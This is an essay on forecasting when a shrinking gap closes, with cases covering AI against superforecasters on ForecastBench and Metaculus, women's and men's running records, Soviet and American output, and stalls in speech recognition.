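The simplest way to predict a date of parity is to divide the gap by the amount it shrinks each year. If people lead AI by 20 points and their lead has been shrinking by 8 points a year, parity is 20 / 8 = 2.5 years away. This assumes that the gap will keep shrinking by the same amount each year and that 8 points is the true rate, although the forecaster has only estimated it from a few noisy results.

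### How far off the date can be

Suppose the last four yearly measurements of the gap were 44, 42, 28 and 20 points, so it shrank by 2, 14 and then 8 points. Statisticians often describe such data as a random walk with drift:

next year's gap = this year's gap − drift + shock

The drift is the average yearly narrowing, here 8 points. The shock is a random amount that varies from year to year, with a standard deviation of 6 points. Shocks have lasting effects in this model, so after a bad year the gap continues from its new level instead of returning to the old trend line.

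The estimated drift depends only on the first and last measurements, because (44 − 20) / 3 is 8 whatever the measurements in between were. If the first measurement had been 39 instead of 44, the estimate would be 6.3 points a year and the wait would be 3.2 years.

With three yearly changes, the standard error of the drift is 6 / √3, or about 3.5 points, so its 95% range is about 1.2 to 14.8 points a year. Dividing the 20-point gap by those rates puts parity 1.4 to 16.5 years away. The range extends much further on the late side because halving the drift adds 2.5 years to the wait, while doubling it shortens the wait by only 1.25.

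Even this range is too narrow, because it treats the 6 points of noise as known. If the forecaster also estimated the noise from the same three changes, the range for the drift would be −6.9 to 22.9. A negative drift means that the gap is growing, so the data wouldn't rule out that AI is falling behind. Ten yearly changes with a known noise of 6 would narrow the range for parity to between 1.7 and 4.7 years, but few benchmarks last ten years, and AI closed the gap on OSWorld in less than two years.

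The range also leaves out future shocks. Even if the forecaster knew that the drift was exactly 8, those shocks alone would spread the date over roughly one to five and a half years.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula that combines both kinds of error:

expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

K is the standard deviation of the shocks, τ is how many years ahead the forecast looks, and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The τ comes from future shocks, which partly cancel each other out. The τ²/m comes from the error in the drift, which pushes the forecast in the same direction every year. The two are equal when the forecast looks as far ahead as the data go back, and beyond that point the error in the drift dominates. In the example, K is 6 and m is 3:

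| Years ahead | Expected gap | Typical error from shocks | Typical error from drift | Combined | Chance that AI is level or ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 6.9 | 4% |
| 2.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 8.7 | 12.8 | 50% |
| 5 | −20 | 13.4 | 17.3 | 21.9 | 82% |
| 10 | −60 | 19.0 | 34.6 | 39.5 | 94% |

There is an 18% chance that people will still be ahead in five years, which is twice the predicted wait. If the forecaster has to estimate K from the data, the expected squared error, measured against that estimate, grows by a further factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), where m is the number of yearly changes. This factor is 2 for five yearly changes and undefined for three, because the denominator is then zero.

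Farmer and Lafond tested the approach on the costs of technologies such as transistors, solar panels and industrial chemicals. For many past dates, they used only the five latest yearly changes to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, which gave them more than 6,000 forecasts to check. The errors grew with the horizon much as the theory predicted, once they allowed for the tendency of one year's shock to resemble the last, which makes long-range errors larger. They could therefore estimate how likely an outcome was, such as a roughly 5% chance that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

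This is good evidence that trends in technology can be worth extending, and that the likely error can be estimated in advance. But Farmer and Lafond kept only the 53 technologies, out of 66, whose costs had clearly fallen over the whole record. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which those would be, so real forecasts would presumably have done somewhat worse. They also worked with the logarithm of cost, which can keep falling indefinitely, whereas a benchmark score has a maximum.

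Their results also suggest that 6 points of noise on a drift of 8 is not unusually high. Technologies that improved faster were less predictable, and for the fastest-improving ones the standard deviation of the shocks was about four fifths of the yearly improvement.

### The ForecastBench projection

In October 2025, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute predicted when AI would match superforecasters at predicting world events. They used ForecastBench, a benchmark introduced the year before (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025). Forecasters estimate the probability of events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't leak into training data. Half the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. A computer generates the other half from data series. An example is whether a share price or the number of protests in a country will rise by a given date.

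The Brier score measures accuracy as the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In the first comparison, which used 200 questions, superforecasters were clearly more accurate than the best AI model (p < 0.001).

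In October 2025 the superforecasters' score was 0.081, and that of the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, was 0.101. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the best AI score was improving by about 0.016 a year. They projected parity for November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. They were responding to a disagreement between the statistician Nate Silver, who expected AI to need 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen, who expected one or two.

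Dividing 0.020 by 0.016 gives 15 months, but it isn't obvious when to start counting. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, and no model on the leaderboard had beaten it by October. Counting from its release gives May 2026, and counting from October gives January 2027. Bastani and colleagues extended a trend line instead. A line that falls by 0.016 a year and reaches 0.081 in November 2026 would have been at about 0.109 in February 2025, so GPT-4.5 was about half a year ahead of the trend when it came out.

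Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds updated the projection in January 2026, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. The central date was still November 2026, and the interval had narrowed slightly, to between January 2026 and November 2027. The gap had fallen from 0.020 to 0.017, although the best AI score had not improved. The leading AI, a preview of xAI's Grok 4.20, scored 0.102. With a gap of 0.017, the superforecasters' score must have been about 0.085, up from 0.081, even though they had made no new forecasts.

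The human score can change as more questions resolve, because it is partly an estimate. The superforecasters and the latest models had no questions in common, so the researchers adjust every score for the difficulty of the questions. For market questions, they measure difficulty by how wrong the market price was. For computer-generated questions, they estimate question difficulty and forecaster skill together, much as item response theory does.

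### What happened by July 2026

On 16 July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best came from the startup Cassi AI, with others from xAI and Google DeepMind. For the two types of question, the dates compare like this:

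| Questions | Parity projected in October 2025 | Parity projected in January 2026 | What the institute reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | March 2026 | August 2026 | One named system ahead in July 2026 |
| Computer-generated | June 2026 | June 2026 | AI level in May 2026 |
| All | November 2026 | November 2026 | Several systems statistically indistinguishable in July 2026 |

The projected date for all questions was later than the date for either type, probably because different models led on each. In October 2025, OpenAI's o3 was the best on the computer-generated questions and GPT-4.5 on the market ones, but a system has to do well on both types to get a high overall score.

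The announcement came four months before the central date and well inside the interval. However, the projection was for the date when the best AI score would equal the human score, while the July result was that any remaining difference could be due to chance. The second standard is easier to meet, especially on a small test.

### Why "no significant difference" isn't parity

The institute tested whether each system was less accurate than the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.16 means that a system as good as the superforecasters would fall at least this far behind 16% of the time. That is too often to rule out equality, but it doesn't show that equality is likely. A system with that p-value trails by about one standard error, and the 95% interval would run from about one standard error ahead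 to three behind.

*The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous Dominus (2026), gives figures from August that show how wide the uncertainty is. On market questions, Cassi beat the market price by 0.0220 Brier points (95% interval 0.0055 to 0.0403) and the superforecasters beat it by 0.0173 (0.0016 to 0.0354). Cassi was therefore about 0.005 ahead of the superforecasters, but when the two intervals are combined, its true position could be anywhere from 0.020 behind them to 0.029 ahead. A deficit of 0.020 would be as large as the whole gap the researchers reported in October 2025.

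The main reason is the small number of human forecasts. By August only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved. Those 57 count for half of their overall score, because ForecastBench weights the two types of question equally.

To establish parity, a researcher would choose a margin in advance, say 0.005 Brier points, and show that the entire confidence interval for the gap lies within it. On market questions, that would take about 24 times as many resolved questions, because the interval narrows only with the square root of the number of questions. Without a margin, a less precise test makes parity easier to claim. A system that trails by three standard errors is clearly behind, but with a quarter as many questions the same gap would be only 1.5 standard errors and count as "indistinguishable" at the usual threshold.

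The institute itself wrote that the intervals overlapped substantially, that the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead, and that the comparison with the 2024 forecasts was getting less reliable over time. The word "likely" in its title seems fair for the claim that AI was close to the superforecasters on these questions, but not for the claim that the two were equal.

### The best of many entries

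Comparing the best AI entry with the superforecasters also favours AI, because the best entry is partly the luckiest one. Suppose 20 systems are each one standard error worse than the superforecasters. Each has a 16% chance of coming out ahead through luck. If their luck were independent, there would be a 97% chance that at least one came out ahead, and the top one would on average seem to lead by almost a full standard error.

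By August 2026, ForecastBench had 527 entries with enough resolved market questions for Dominus to test. Many of them use the same underlying models and answer the same questions, so their luck is correlated and the bias is smaller than it would be for 527 separate attempts. Several developers' systems were also close to the human score, which luck in a single entry can't explain. But all the systems were compared with the same set of human forecasts, so bad luck in those forecasts would have helped every system.

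Testing the winner again on fresh data removes this bias. In early 2026, Cassi also competed against ten professional forecasters on 99 questions in a tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus. It ranked below all ten by the individual scores Metaculus published, though the intervals around those scores overlapped and Cassi has since improved its system.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, disputed the announcement in *Not So Fast*. It objected that the human forecasts dated from July 2024, that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, and that AI might simply be copying market prices. It also argued that many of the questions were unlike those decision-makers ask. The company has a commercial interest in the dispute, but each objection can be checked to some extent.

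Superforecasters have probably not become much better in two years, except by using AI themselves. The age of their forecasts matters more because they and the AI systems answered different questions, so the comparison relies on an adjustment for difficulty. Trends in the published scores can also be misleading. Dominus found that the superforecasters' market score on ForecastBench's index, where higher is better, fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts and their accuracy relative to the market hadn't changed. The score fell because the index depends on the average difficulty of all market questions, which had risen. For the same reason, their lead over the market price shrank from 4.0 index points to 3.3.

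The forecasts also cover different time spans. For each computer-generated question, forecasters give probabilities for dates from a week to ten years ahead. Cassi's leading entry is labelled 10 May 2026, so by mid-July only its forecasts for one week and one month ahead could have come due. The superforecasters had already been scored on forecasts a year ahead. Their three-year forecasts will not come due until July 2027.

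Good Judgment had a strong example of a model copying market prices. Forecasters on ForecastBench's main leaderboard see a recent market price with each market question, and the October post had already reported that GPT-4.5 mostly repeated it. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Part of the gap that the October projection started from was therefore between superforecasters and the market.

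Dominus examined how far this goes. When the institute ran its own models without the market price, they typically scored 51.5 on the index, hardly better than the 50 for always answering 50%. With the price they scored 68.1, but they would have scored about 70.9 if they had submitted it unchanged. Of the 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market. (That comparison uses the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the one in the prompt and somewhat more accurate.)

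Copying the market can't explain Cassi's lead, though, because a copier can at best equal the market and Cassi beat it. Only Cassi and the superforecasters had an advantage over the market that was clearly more than chance when tested individually, and neither result survives a correction for testing 527 entries at once. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and some mentioned them when explaining their forecasts. Cassi's system compares its own forecast with the price and reviews its forecast if the two differ a lot, which is sensible for a person to do too. The objection is right about most of the leaderboard, but it applies to Cassi about as much as to the superforecasters.

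Good Judgment also cited a *Financial Times* test of forecasts about the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. It said that an AI system relied heavily on the market forecast and only equalled it, while superforecasters beat it. In September 2025, for instance, superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, when the market's figure was in the low 90s. The test began with decisions in November 2024, so it can cover little more than a dozen of them. Forecasting 100% instead of 92% improves the Brier score on one question by only 0.006, and the 100% forecast would have scored very badly if the Fed had left rates unchanged. This is weak evidence about forecasting in general, but it fits the worry that AI can match a good consensus but not improve on it.

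The objection about teamwork and updating is the hardest to answer from ForecastBench. Good Judgment points to a randomised trial in which teams of forecasters consistently beat individuals. The institute scores the median of the superforecasters' separate forecasts, which captures the benefit of averaging but not of discussion. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but seems not to have published results by early December. Good Judgment expects that round to have the same flaw if people again work alone and forecast only once.

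### Tests against people who could confer

Metaculus has run a comparison between AI systems and professional forecasters that avoids several of these problems. It picks ten forecasters, called Pros, for their records on the platform. The Pros have three days for each question, and they can see each other's forecasts and discuss them in comments. The AI systems, called bots, answer the same questions but can't see the Pros' forecasts. To avoid rewarding luck, Metaculus picks the ten best bots by their scores on a separate set of questions, then compares their combined forecast with that of the Pros.

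The score for each yes-or-no question is

100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. An average of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, and an average of −1.25 means about 1% less.

| Season | Bots' average score against Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
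| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.6 to 6.1 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the latest season, and the interval given here is calculated from its p-value of 0.935. The summer average is closer to zero than the spring one, but its interval is wider, so it is weaker evidence that the two sides are nearly equal. The spring result rules out a Pro lead of more than about 5 points, while the summer result allows one of more than 6. As Metaculus said of the spring result, failing to detect a difference between the teams is not the same as a tie. Individually, four of the ten Pros still beat every bot in the summer.

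These results remove much of the objection about teamwork, because the Pros could confer and still led by very little. Good Judgment had quoted Metaculus saying that its Pros led "by a large margin", which was true of the results up to mid-2025. But the much closer spring result came out in September, after Good Judgment's reply.

The table also shows that calculated dates of parity can be unreliable. In mid-2025, a forecaster with only the first four results would have seen the gap grow from 11 points to 20, so dividing the gap by its yearly narrowing would have given no date of parity. Over the following year, the gap almost disappeared. Metaculus noted that the intervals were wide enough that the true gap could have been about 15 points in all four of those seasons. On ForecastBench, meanwhile, the best AI score was steadily approaching the human one. Extrapolating from the two sources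 could therefore have led to opposite conclusions about when AI would match top forecasters.

Another Metaculus competition, the Metaculus Cup, rewards forecasters for being accurate throughout the life of a question, which favors those who update their forecasts. In the cup that ended in September 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants, according to the Hindustan Times. One developer had built the winning bot in less than 150 hours. These results show that AI can keep forecasts up to date at a high level. But the human entrants weren't necessarily the best in the world, the questions covered only a few months, and judging by the top places again rewards luck. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies involved, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

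In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) estimated that AI would pass its Pros by mid-2027, more than half a year later than the date for ForecastBench. The two projections don't necessarily conflict, because the Metaculus one appears to be for ordinary models that all receive the same simple prompt. Its tournaments are also open to specialised systems that search for news, run several models and combine their answers. In spring 2026, the best bot with the simple prompt came only 18th of 173, while a team of specialised bots was nearly level with the Pros. Specialised bots may therefore pass the Pros before mid-2027, but the estimate could still be about right for ordinary models.

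### Why the projection came close

The ForecastBench projection did better than most people's judgement. A survey published in February 2026 asked when AI would beat the benchmark's superforecasters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives the median answers as 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among AI experts and 2033 among the public. If AI takes a clear lead within the next few months, the projection will have been closer than any of these medians. If that takes another year, the superforecasters' median will have been about as close as the projection, which will still have been closer than the other two. Many of the superforecasters who gave an early date added that beating the benchmark wouldn't mean much.

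The forecast benefited from the gap being small compared with yearly progress. In October 2025, AI was about 15 months of progress behind. If it had improved at half the expected rate, parity would have come 15 months later than forecast, just after the end of the interval. In the example at the start of this section, the gap was two and a half years of progress, so the same mistake would have made the forecast two and a half years too early.

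The projection may also have come close partly because of improvements it did not account for. Bastani and colleagues fitted their trend to models with simple prompts and no access to news, and warned that this probably understated what AI could do. The systems that reached parity had search tools, and Cassi's also combined several models and adjusted its answers towards the market price. In January, that adjustment alone improved its score by nearly 0.01 Brier points, equal to about seven months of progress at the October rate. Without such systems, the announcement would presumably have come later.

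How much later depends on how far ordinary models lag behind. In November 2026, Scott Alexander estimated the lag at about six months on his blog Astral Codex Ten and expected ordinary models to match top human forecasters by the end of the year. That would be very close to the original date. But he was writing about standard questions like those on ForecastBench. About a year earlier, the institute had tested AI on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock-market crash, and the AI did significantly worse. The experts Alexander spoke to believed top superforecasters were still ahead on those.

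## When has a shrinking gap outside AI stopped shrinking?

The ForecastBench projection was nearly right about the date, partly because the gap was small and AI kept improving. Forecasters in other fields have been much less accurate when they assumed a shrinking gap would keep shrinking. Two well-documented examples are the gaps between men's and women's running records and between Soviet and American output.

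### Equal marathon records by 1998

In January 1992, the physiologists Whipp and Ward published a one-page letter in *Nature* titled *Will women soon outrun men?* They converted world running records into average speeds, plotted them by decade, and fitted a straight line to each event. The men's data covered the whole century and distances from 200 metres to the marathon. For women, they had enough data only for the marathon and, since the 1920s, for races up to 1,500 metres.

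In the shorter races, men's speeds had risen by 5.7 to 7.6 metres per minute each decade and women's by 14.0 to 17.9. In the marathon, men's had risen by 9.2 and women's by 37.8. Whipp and Ward wrote that they could not resist extending the lines, "despite the potential pitfalls". The extended lines for the marathon crossed in 1998, at a time of 2:01:59, and those for the shorter races crossed in the first half of the 21st century.

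Whipp and Ward acknowledged that equality seemed improbable at first, since none of the women who held these records could have met the men's qualifying standard for the 1992 Olympics. But they were more impressed by the rates of improvement. They added that it would become clear only in the future whether those rates would slow.

Both marathon records fell in 1998, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Da Costa Snaps World Mark in Marathon by 45 Seconds*. Tegla Loroupe of Kenya ran 2:20:47 in April and Ronaldo da Costa of Brazil ran 2:06:05 in September, so the women's record was still almost 15 minutes slower than the men's.

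| Date | Men's record | Women's record | Gap as a share of the men's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1970 | 2:08:34 | 3:02:53 | 42% |
| End of 1980 | 2:08:34 | 2:25:41 | 13% |
| End of 1985 | 2:07:12 | 2:21:06 | 10.9% |
| End of 1991 | 2:06:50 | 2:21:06 | 11.2% |
| End of 1998 | 2:06:05 | 2:20:47 | 11.7% |
| July 2026 | 1:59:30 | 2:09:56 | 8.7% |

The latest figure depends heavily on one runner, Ruth Chepng'etich of Kenya, who set the women's record in 2024. Without her run, the gap would be 10.4%. She later received a three-year doping ban, but the record stands because she set it before the positive sample was taken.

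The other distances followed the same pattern. Hallam and Amorim (2022), in *Expanding the Gap*, report that the average gap in running records fell from 30% in 1922 to 10.7% around 1985 and then levelled off. By 2021 it had widened slightly in six of the eight Olympic distances they examined and narrowed slightly in the other two, the 5,000 metres and the marathon. Rohrer (2024), in *Researcher bias and the enduring gap*, also finds that the gap has stayed near 10% since the 1980s.

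### A sprint in 2156

*Momentous sprint at the 2156 Olympics?* (Tatem, Guerra and colleagues, 2004) made a similar projection in *Nature* twelve years later. It fitted straight lines to the winning times in the Olympic 100 metres, using men's results since 1900 and women's since 1928. The lines crossed at the 2156 Olympics, where the winning time would be 8.079 seconds for women and 8.098 for men. The 95% interval for the crossing ran from 2064 to 2788.

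They also tried more complicated curves but found no evidence that these fitted significantly better. This is weak support for a straight line, because the Olympics supply only one winning time for each sex every four years. *Universality, Limits and Predictability of Gold-Medal Performances at the Olympic Games*, another analysis of Olympic results, used curves that level off and predicted a permanent gap of about 14%. Its estimate for women was uncertain, because the data were also compatible with a limit that the paper called unrealistic.

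The gap between men's and women's raw times in the Olympic 100 metres shows little sign of steady narrowing after the middle of the twentieth century. According to the University of Southampton's *Women tracking men in the 100 metre sprint* (2004), the gap was 1.4 seconds in 1928 and 1.1 in 1952. It was below one second at most of the Games from 1988 to 2000, but was back up to 1.08 in 2004.

The biostatistician Kenneth Rice pointed out that the same analysis predicts sprint times below zero in about 2636. The interval has a similar problem at its late end, 2788, where the published line for men gives a winning time of about one second.

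The projection may not have been entirely serious. HealthDay's *Women Will Outsprint Men at 100 Meters -- Maybe* (2004) reports that Tatem called it a back-of-the-envelope exercise, and Calling Bullshit's *The gender gap in 100-meter dash times* suggests that it was a joke about extrapolation. The latter also compared the lines with results from the next three Olympics. All the results fell within the predicted ranges, but the women's times were mostly slower than the line, and including them moved the projected crossing more than eighty years later. A line can therefore predict the next few results fairly well without reliably predicting when two lines will meet.

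### Why women stopped gaining on men

Women had improved so quickly largely because sport was opening up to them. *Do women reduce the gap to men in ultra-marathon running?* recounts how an organiser tried to remove Kathrine Switzer from the Boston Marathon as she ran it in 1967. Boston officially admitted women in 1972, and the Olympics added a women's marathon in 1984. More women began to compete, and they could train more and earn money from running.

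Such changes produce large gains at first. A runner who goes from two training sessions a week to four will usually improve more than one who goes from ten to twelve, and the first few thousand women to take up an event will raise the record more than the next few thousand. In 1972, Congress passed Title IX, a law requiring equal opportunities in education, including school and college sport. Hallam and Amorim note that the gap at the US Olympic trials fell from 17.3% that year to about 12% by 1980. It has been stable since then.

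Equal access doesn't remove the physical differences between men and women. Male puberty, mainly through testosterone, gives men more muscle, less body fat and a greater capacity to take up oxygen. Part of the gap between the records was therefore temporary and shrank as women gained access, but the part due to these physical differences remained. Whipp and Ward drew their lines as if the whole gap were temporary.

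Some of the remaining gap may have social causes. Hallam and Amorim compared the 20 fastest men and women of each year and found a larger gap between the 20th-ranked runners than between the top-ranked ones, by 1.3 to 2.1 percentage points in the long-distance events. They think this reflects less depth in women's competition, and that better opportunities for women could narrow the gap somewhat.

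Doping is a more contested explanation. Seiler and Sailer (1997), in *The Gender Gap*, averaged the times of the top six finishers in 182 championship finals from 1952 to 1996, after correcting for wind, altitude and hand timing. Leaving out the marathon, they found the gap grew from 11% in the mid-1980s to 12% in the mid-1990s. They attribute this to random drug testing, which began in 1989, because anabolic steroids seem to help women more than men. East Germany, the Soviet Union and their allies took nearly 70% of the placement points in women's races in the 1970s and 1980s but lost that dominance in the 1990s.

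But the East German and Soviet sports systems collapsed at about the same time, so we can't use the timing to separate the effect of drug testing from that of losing state support. The gap had also stopped narrowing around 1985, before random testing began. Tatem and colleagues found no evidence for the doping explanation in their sprint data, although data with only one winning time per Olympics could easily hide such an effect. Doping could plausibly explain why the gap widened a little after the 1980s, but it doesn't explain well why the long decline ended. If doping did improve women's records in the 1980s, the straight-line forecasts projected another temporary effect into the future.

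### How large was the Soviet economy?

To compare two countries' output, economists have to value steel, haircuts and tanks in a single set of prices, and the result depends on which country's prices they use. Greenslade's *Rubles Versus Dollars*, a CIA article from the early 1960s, reports that Soviet output in 1955 was 53% of American output in dollar prices but only 27% in rouble prices. Officials usually quoted the geometric mean of the two, 38%.

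Each country tends to produce more of whatever is relatively cheap there. The Soviet Union produced a lot of machinery and weapons, which were expensive in America compared with consumer goods, so dollar prices made its output look large. Rouble prices put a high value on consumer goods, which America produced in abundance. Greenslade's figures for 1960 show how much this mattered:

| | Soviet output as a share of American, in roubles | In dollars |
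|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 25% | 45% |
| Investment | 87% | 131% |
| Defence | 96% | 103% |
| Whole economy | 33% | 66% |

Greenslade notes that the discrepancy was about as large when economists compared Italy with the United States, so the artificial prices of a planned economy were not the main reason for it.

The gap had narrowed since 1955 in both dollar and rouble prices. If the Soviet share had kept growing at the rate these estimates imply, Soviet output would have overtaken American output around 1970 in dollar prices but not until around 1988 in rouble prices. Greenslade wrote that if Soviet output reached 103% of American output in dollars and 57% in roubles, nobody could say whether the Soviet Union had caught up.

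### The overtaking date that kept receding

The 1961 edition of Paul Samuelson's *Economics*, the best-selling economics textbook of the period, had a graph forecasting Soviet and American output. It started with American output at twice the Soviet level in 1960 and showed a range of future growth for each country. Cafe Hayek's *Growing Fast and Getting Nowhere* (2006) notes that even the slowest Soviet growth on the graph was faster than the fastest American growth.

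*The fragility of a discipline when a model has monopoly status* (Levy and Peart, 2006) gives the years in which three editions of Paul Samuelson's textbook projected that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one. Marginal Revolution's *Soviet Growth & American Textbooks* gives the years projected in the 1980 edition.

| Edition | Earlier date | Later date | Years from publication |
|---|---|---|---|
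| 1961 | 1984 | 1997 | 23 to 36 |
| 1967 | 1977 | 1995 | 10 to 28 |
| 1970 | 1988 | 2005 | 18 to 35 |
| 1980 | 2002 | 2012 | 22 to 32 |

Both dates from 1961 are based on the fastest Soviet growth on the graph, so they don't cover its full range of uncertainty. The earlier date combines that rate with the slowest American growth, and the later date combines it with the fastest American growth. With slower Soviet growth, the projected overtaking would come even later.

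If both economies grow at constant rates, the calculation is

years to overtaking = ln(American output / Soviet output) / (Soviet growth rate − American growth rate)

When one economy is twice as large as the other, the numerator is ln 2, or 0.69. For the Soviet economy to overtake the American one in 1984, it therefore had to grow about 2.9 percentage points a year faster from 1960 onwards. To overtake in 1997, it had to grow about 1.9 points faster. Even at the slower of those rates, Soviet output would have risen from 50% of American output in 1960 to about 60% in 1970. But the graph in the 1970 edition again started with the Soviet economy at half the American level. The forecast date for overtaking was later because the graph still assumed faster Soviet growth but started ten years later.

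Samuelson's was not the only textbook to do this. According to Marginal Revolution, Campbell McConnell's rival textbook put Soviet output at half the American level in 1963 and again in its 1990 edition, although it reported faster Soviet growth through at least ten editions. In *Soviet growth and American textbooks*, Levy and Peart (2011) found the same combination of faster Soviet growth and a constant ratio of Soviet to American output in textbooks from 1960 to 1980.

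They trace the error partly to a simple model in which every economy makes full use of its resources and chooses only how to divide them, for example between consumption and investment. The Soviet Union invested a larger share of its output, so the model predicted it would grow faster and eventually overtake the United States. The model did not account for whether planners invested the money well.

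In their 2006 paper, Levy and Peart also suggest why economists were slow to give up the forecast. Economists had only one model of central planning, so admitting that the forecast had failed would have meant admitting that the model had too. They found it easier to make excuses, such as the bad weather and shorter working week mentioned in Samuelson's 1967 and 1970 editions.

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks left-wing bias was more important. Levy and Peart reply that two left-leaning textbooks, by Lorie Tarshis and Robert Heilbroner, avoided the error because they described Soviet institutions in more detail. Caplan objects in *Why Were American Econ Textbooks So Pro-Soviet?*, published on Bet On It, that the comparison leaves out strongly right-wing authors. A handful of textbooks can't settle the question, but they show that economists at the time could have avoided the forecast without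 being hostile to the Soviet Union.

The growth behind the forecast was also unusual by Soviet standards. Popov (2006), in *Life Cycle of the Centrally Planned Economy*, estimates that total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used) grew by 0.6% a year in the 1930s and 2.8% in the 1950s, then more slowly in each later decade. The 1961 graph came out just after the fastest decade of Soviet productivity growth. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 without having overtaken the United States.

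### What forecasters could have noticed

Whipp and Ward could have checked their line against the latest women's marathon record. They projected a time of 2:01:59 for 1998, and counting back from there at their fitted rate gives about 2:11 for when their letter appeared. The record was then 2:21:06 and had not changed since April 1985. Minshull (1998), in *Tegla Loroupe sets new world marathon best in Rotterdam*, reports that this record eventually lasted longer than any other marathon record, men's or women's. When the letter appeared, the women's 800-metre record had also stood since 1983 and the 400-metre record since 1985.

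Rohrer accuses Whipp and Ward of ignoring this plateau and attributes such omissions mostly to researcher bias. But Whipp and Ward may have missed it because they plotted records decade by decade, so a stall that had lasted less than seven years could affect one point at most. Tatem and colleagues had less excuse, because Seiler and Sailer had published a much larger set of sprint results seven years earlier that showed the gap widening.

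A note in the 1967 edition of Samuelson's textbook could have warned readers. It said that since 1960 America seemed to have grown at the very top of its projected range and the Soviet Union perhaps at the bottom. That should have made the projected overtaking date later, but the graph on the same page showed an earlier date than the 1961 edition had. Experts also disagreed about the underlying figures. Nutter (1959) had written that specialists on Soviet growth reached "vastly different conclusions" about the facts and how to interpret them.

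Forecasters could have spotted most of these warnings just by comparing the forecast with the newest data. They could also have asked what was causing the gap to shrink, and whether that cause could run out. Some causes can happen only once, such as a sport opening to women or an AI company shifting its budget towards a new training method.

The comparison with AI has limits. Both cases are famous because the forecasts failed, so we can't use them to estimate how often shrinking gaps stop shrinking. Developers can also change almost everything about an AI system, while runners can't redesign their bodies. The physical difference between the sexes was well known in 1992, but we don't know whether AI faces a comparable lasting limit. The limit imposed by central planning came from institutions and incentives that have no obvious counterpart in AI training.

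The running forecasts also compared women with men who kept getting faster, whereas most AI benchmarks compare each new system with a human score that researchers measured once. If Whipp and Ward had used a fixed target, such as the men's 1965 marathon record of 2:12:00, women would have reached it in 2023, when Tigst Assefa of Ethiopia ran 2:11:53. By then the men's record was almost eleven minutes faster.

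## When has AI stalled short of human level, and what ended the stall?

Women's running records stopped gaining on men's in the 1980s, and most of the gap that remained then is still there. AI progress in speech recognition, Go and self-driving cars also stalled below human level, but it later resumed. During each stall, some well-informed people concluded that AI was a long way from matching humans or would never match them.

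### Speech recognition after 2001

Researchers measure speech recognition by its word error rate, which compares a system's transcript with a careful human one:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words in the careful transcript

The best-known test of transcribing conversation is Switchboard, a collection of recorded phone calls in which two strangers discuss a given topic. People on the phone mumble, hesitate and correct themselves, so their speech is much harder to transcribe than speech read aloud. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) gives error rates of 43% for 1995, 19.3% for 2000 and 15.2% for 2004, compared with an estimated 4% for people. A straight line through the first two figures would have reached 4% in 2003.

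The writer Robert Fortner declared speech recognition dead in *Rest in Peas* (2010). He wrote that accuracy had "flat-lined in 2001" at about 80%, while people reached up to 98%, and that more data and computing power no longer helped. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had stopped funding work on conversational speech, and the standards agency NIST had stopped testing it, in 2002 by his account. Fortner thought the statistical approach had reached its limit because computers don't know what words mean. Speech recognition therefore seemed to require the artificial intelligence it had been expected to lead to.

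His dates were wrong. NIST tested English phone conversations until October 2004, according to its *Rich Transcription Evaluation*, and error rates fell a lot in the last year of testing. *The 2004 BBN/LIMSI 20xRT English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Prasad, Matsoukas and colleagues, 2005) reports that the error rate on an unchanged test fell from 17.5% in 2003 to 13.5% in 2004. *Advances in Speech Transcription at IBM under the DARPA EARS Program* (Chen, Kingsbury and colleagues, 2006) reports that IBM got 16.1% of the words wrong on NIST's 2003 test, compared with 20.4% for the best system a year earlier.

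More data helped. Both teams had several times as much transcribed speech to train on as before. In one of Prasad and colleagues' comparisons, the new recordings and transcripts alone cut the error rate from 24.6% to 21.5%.

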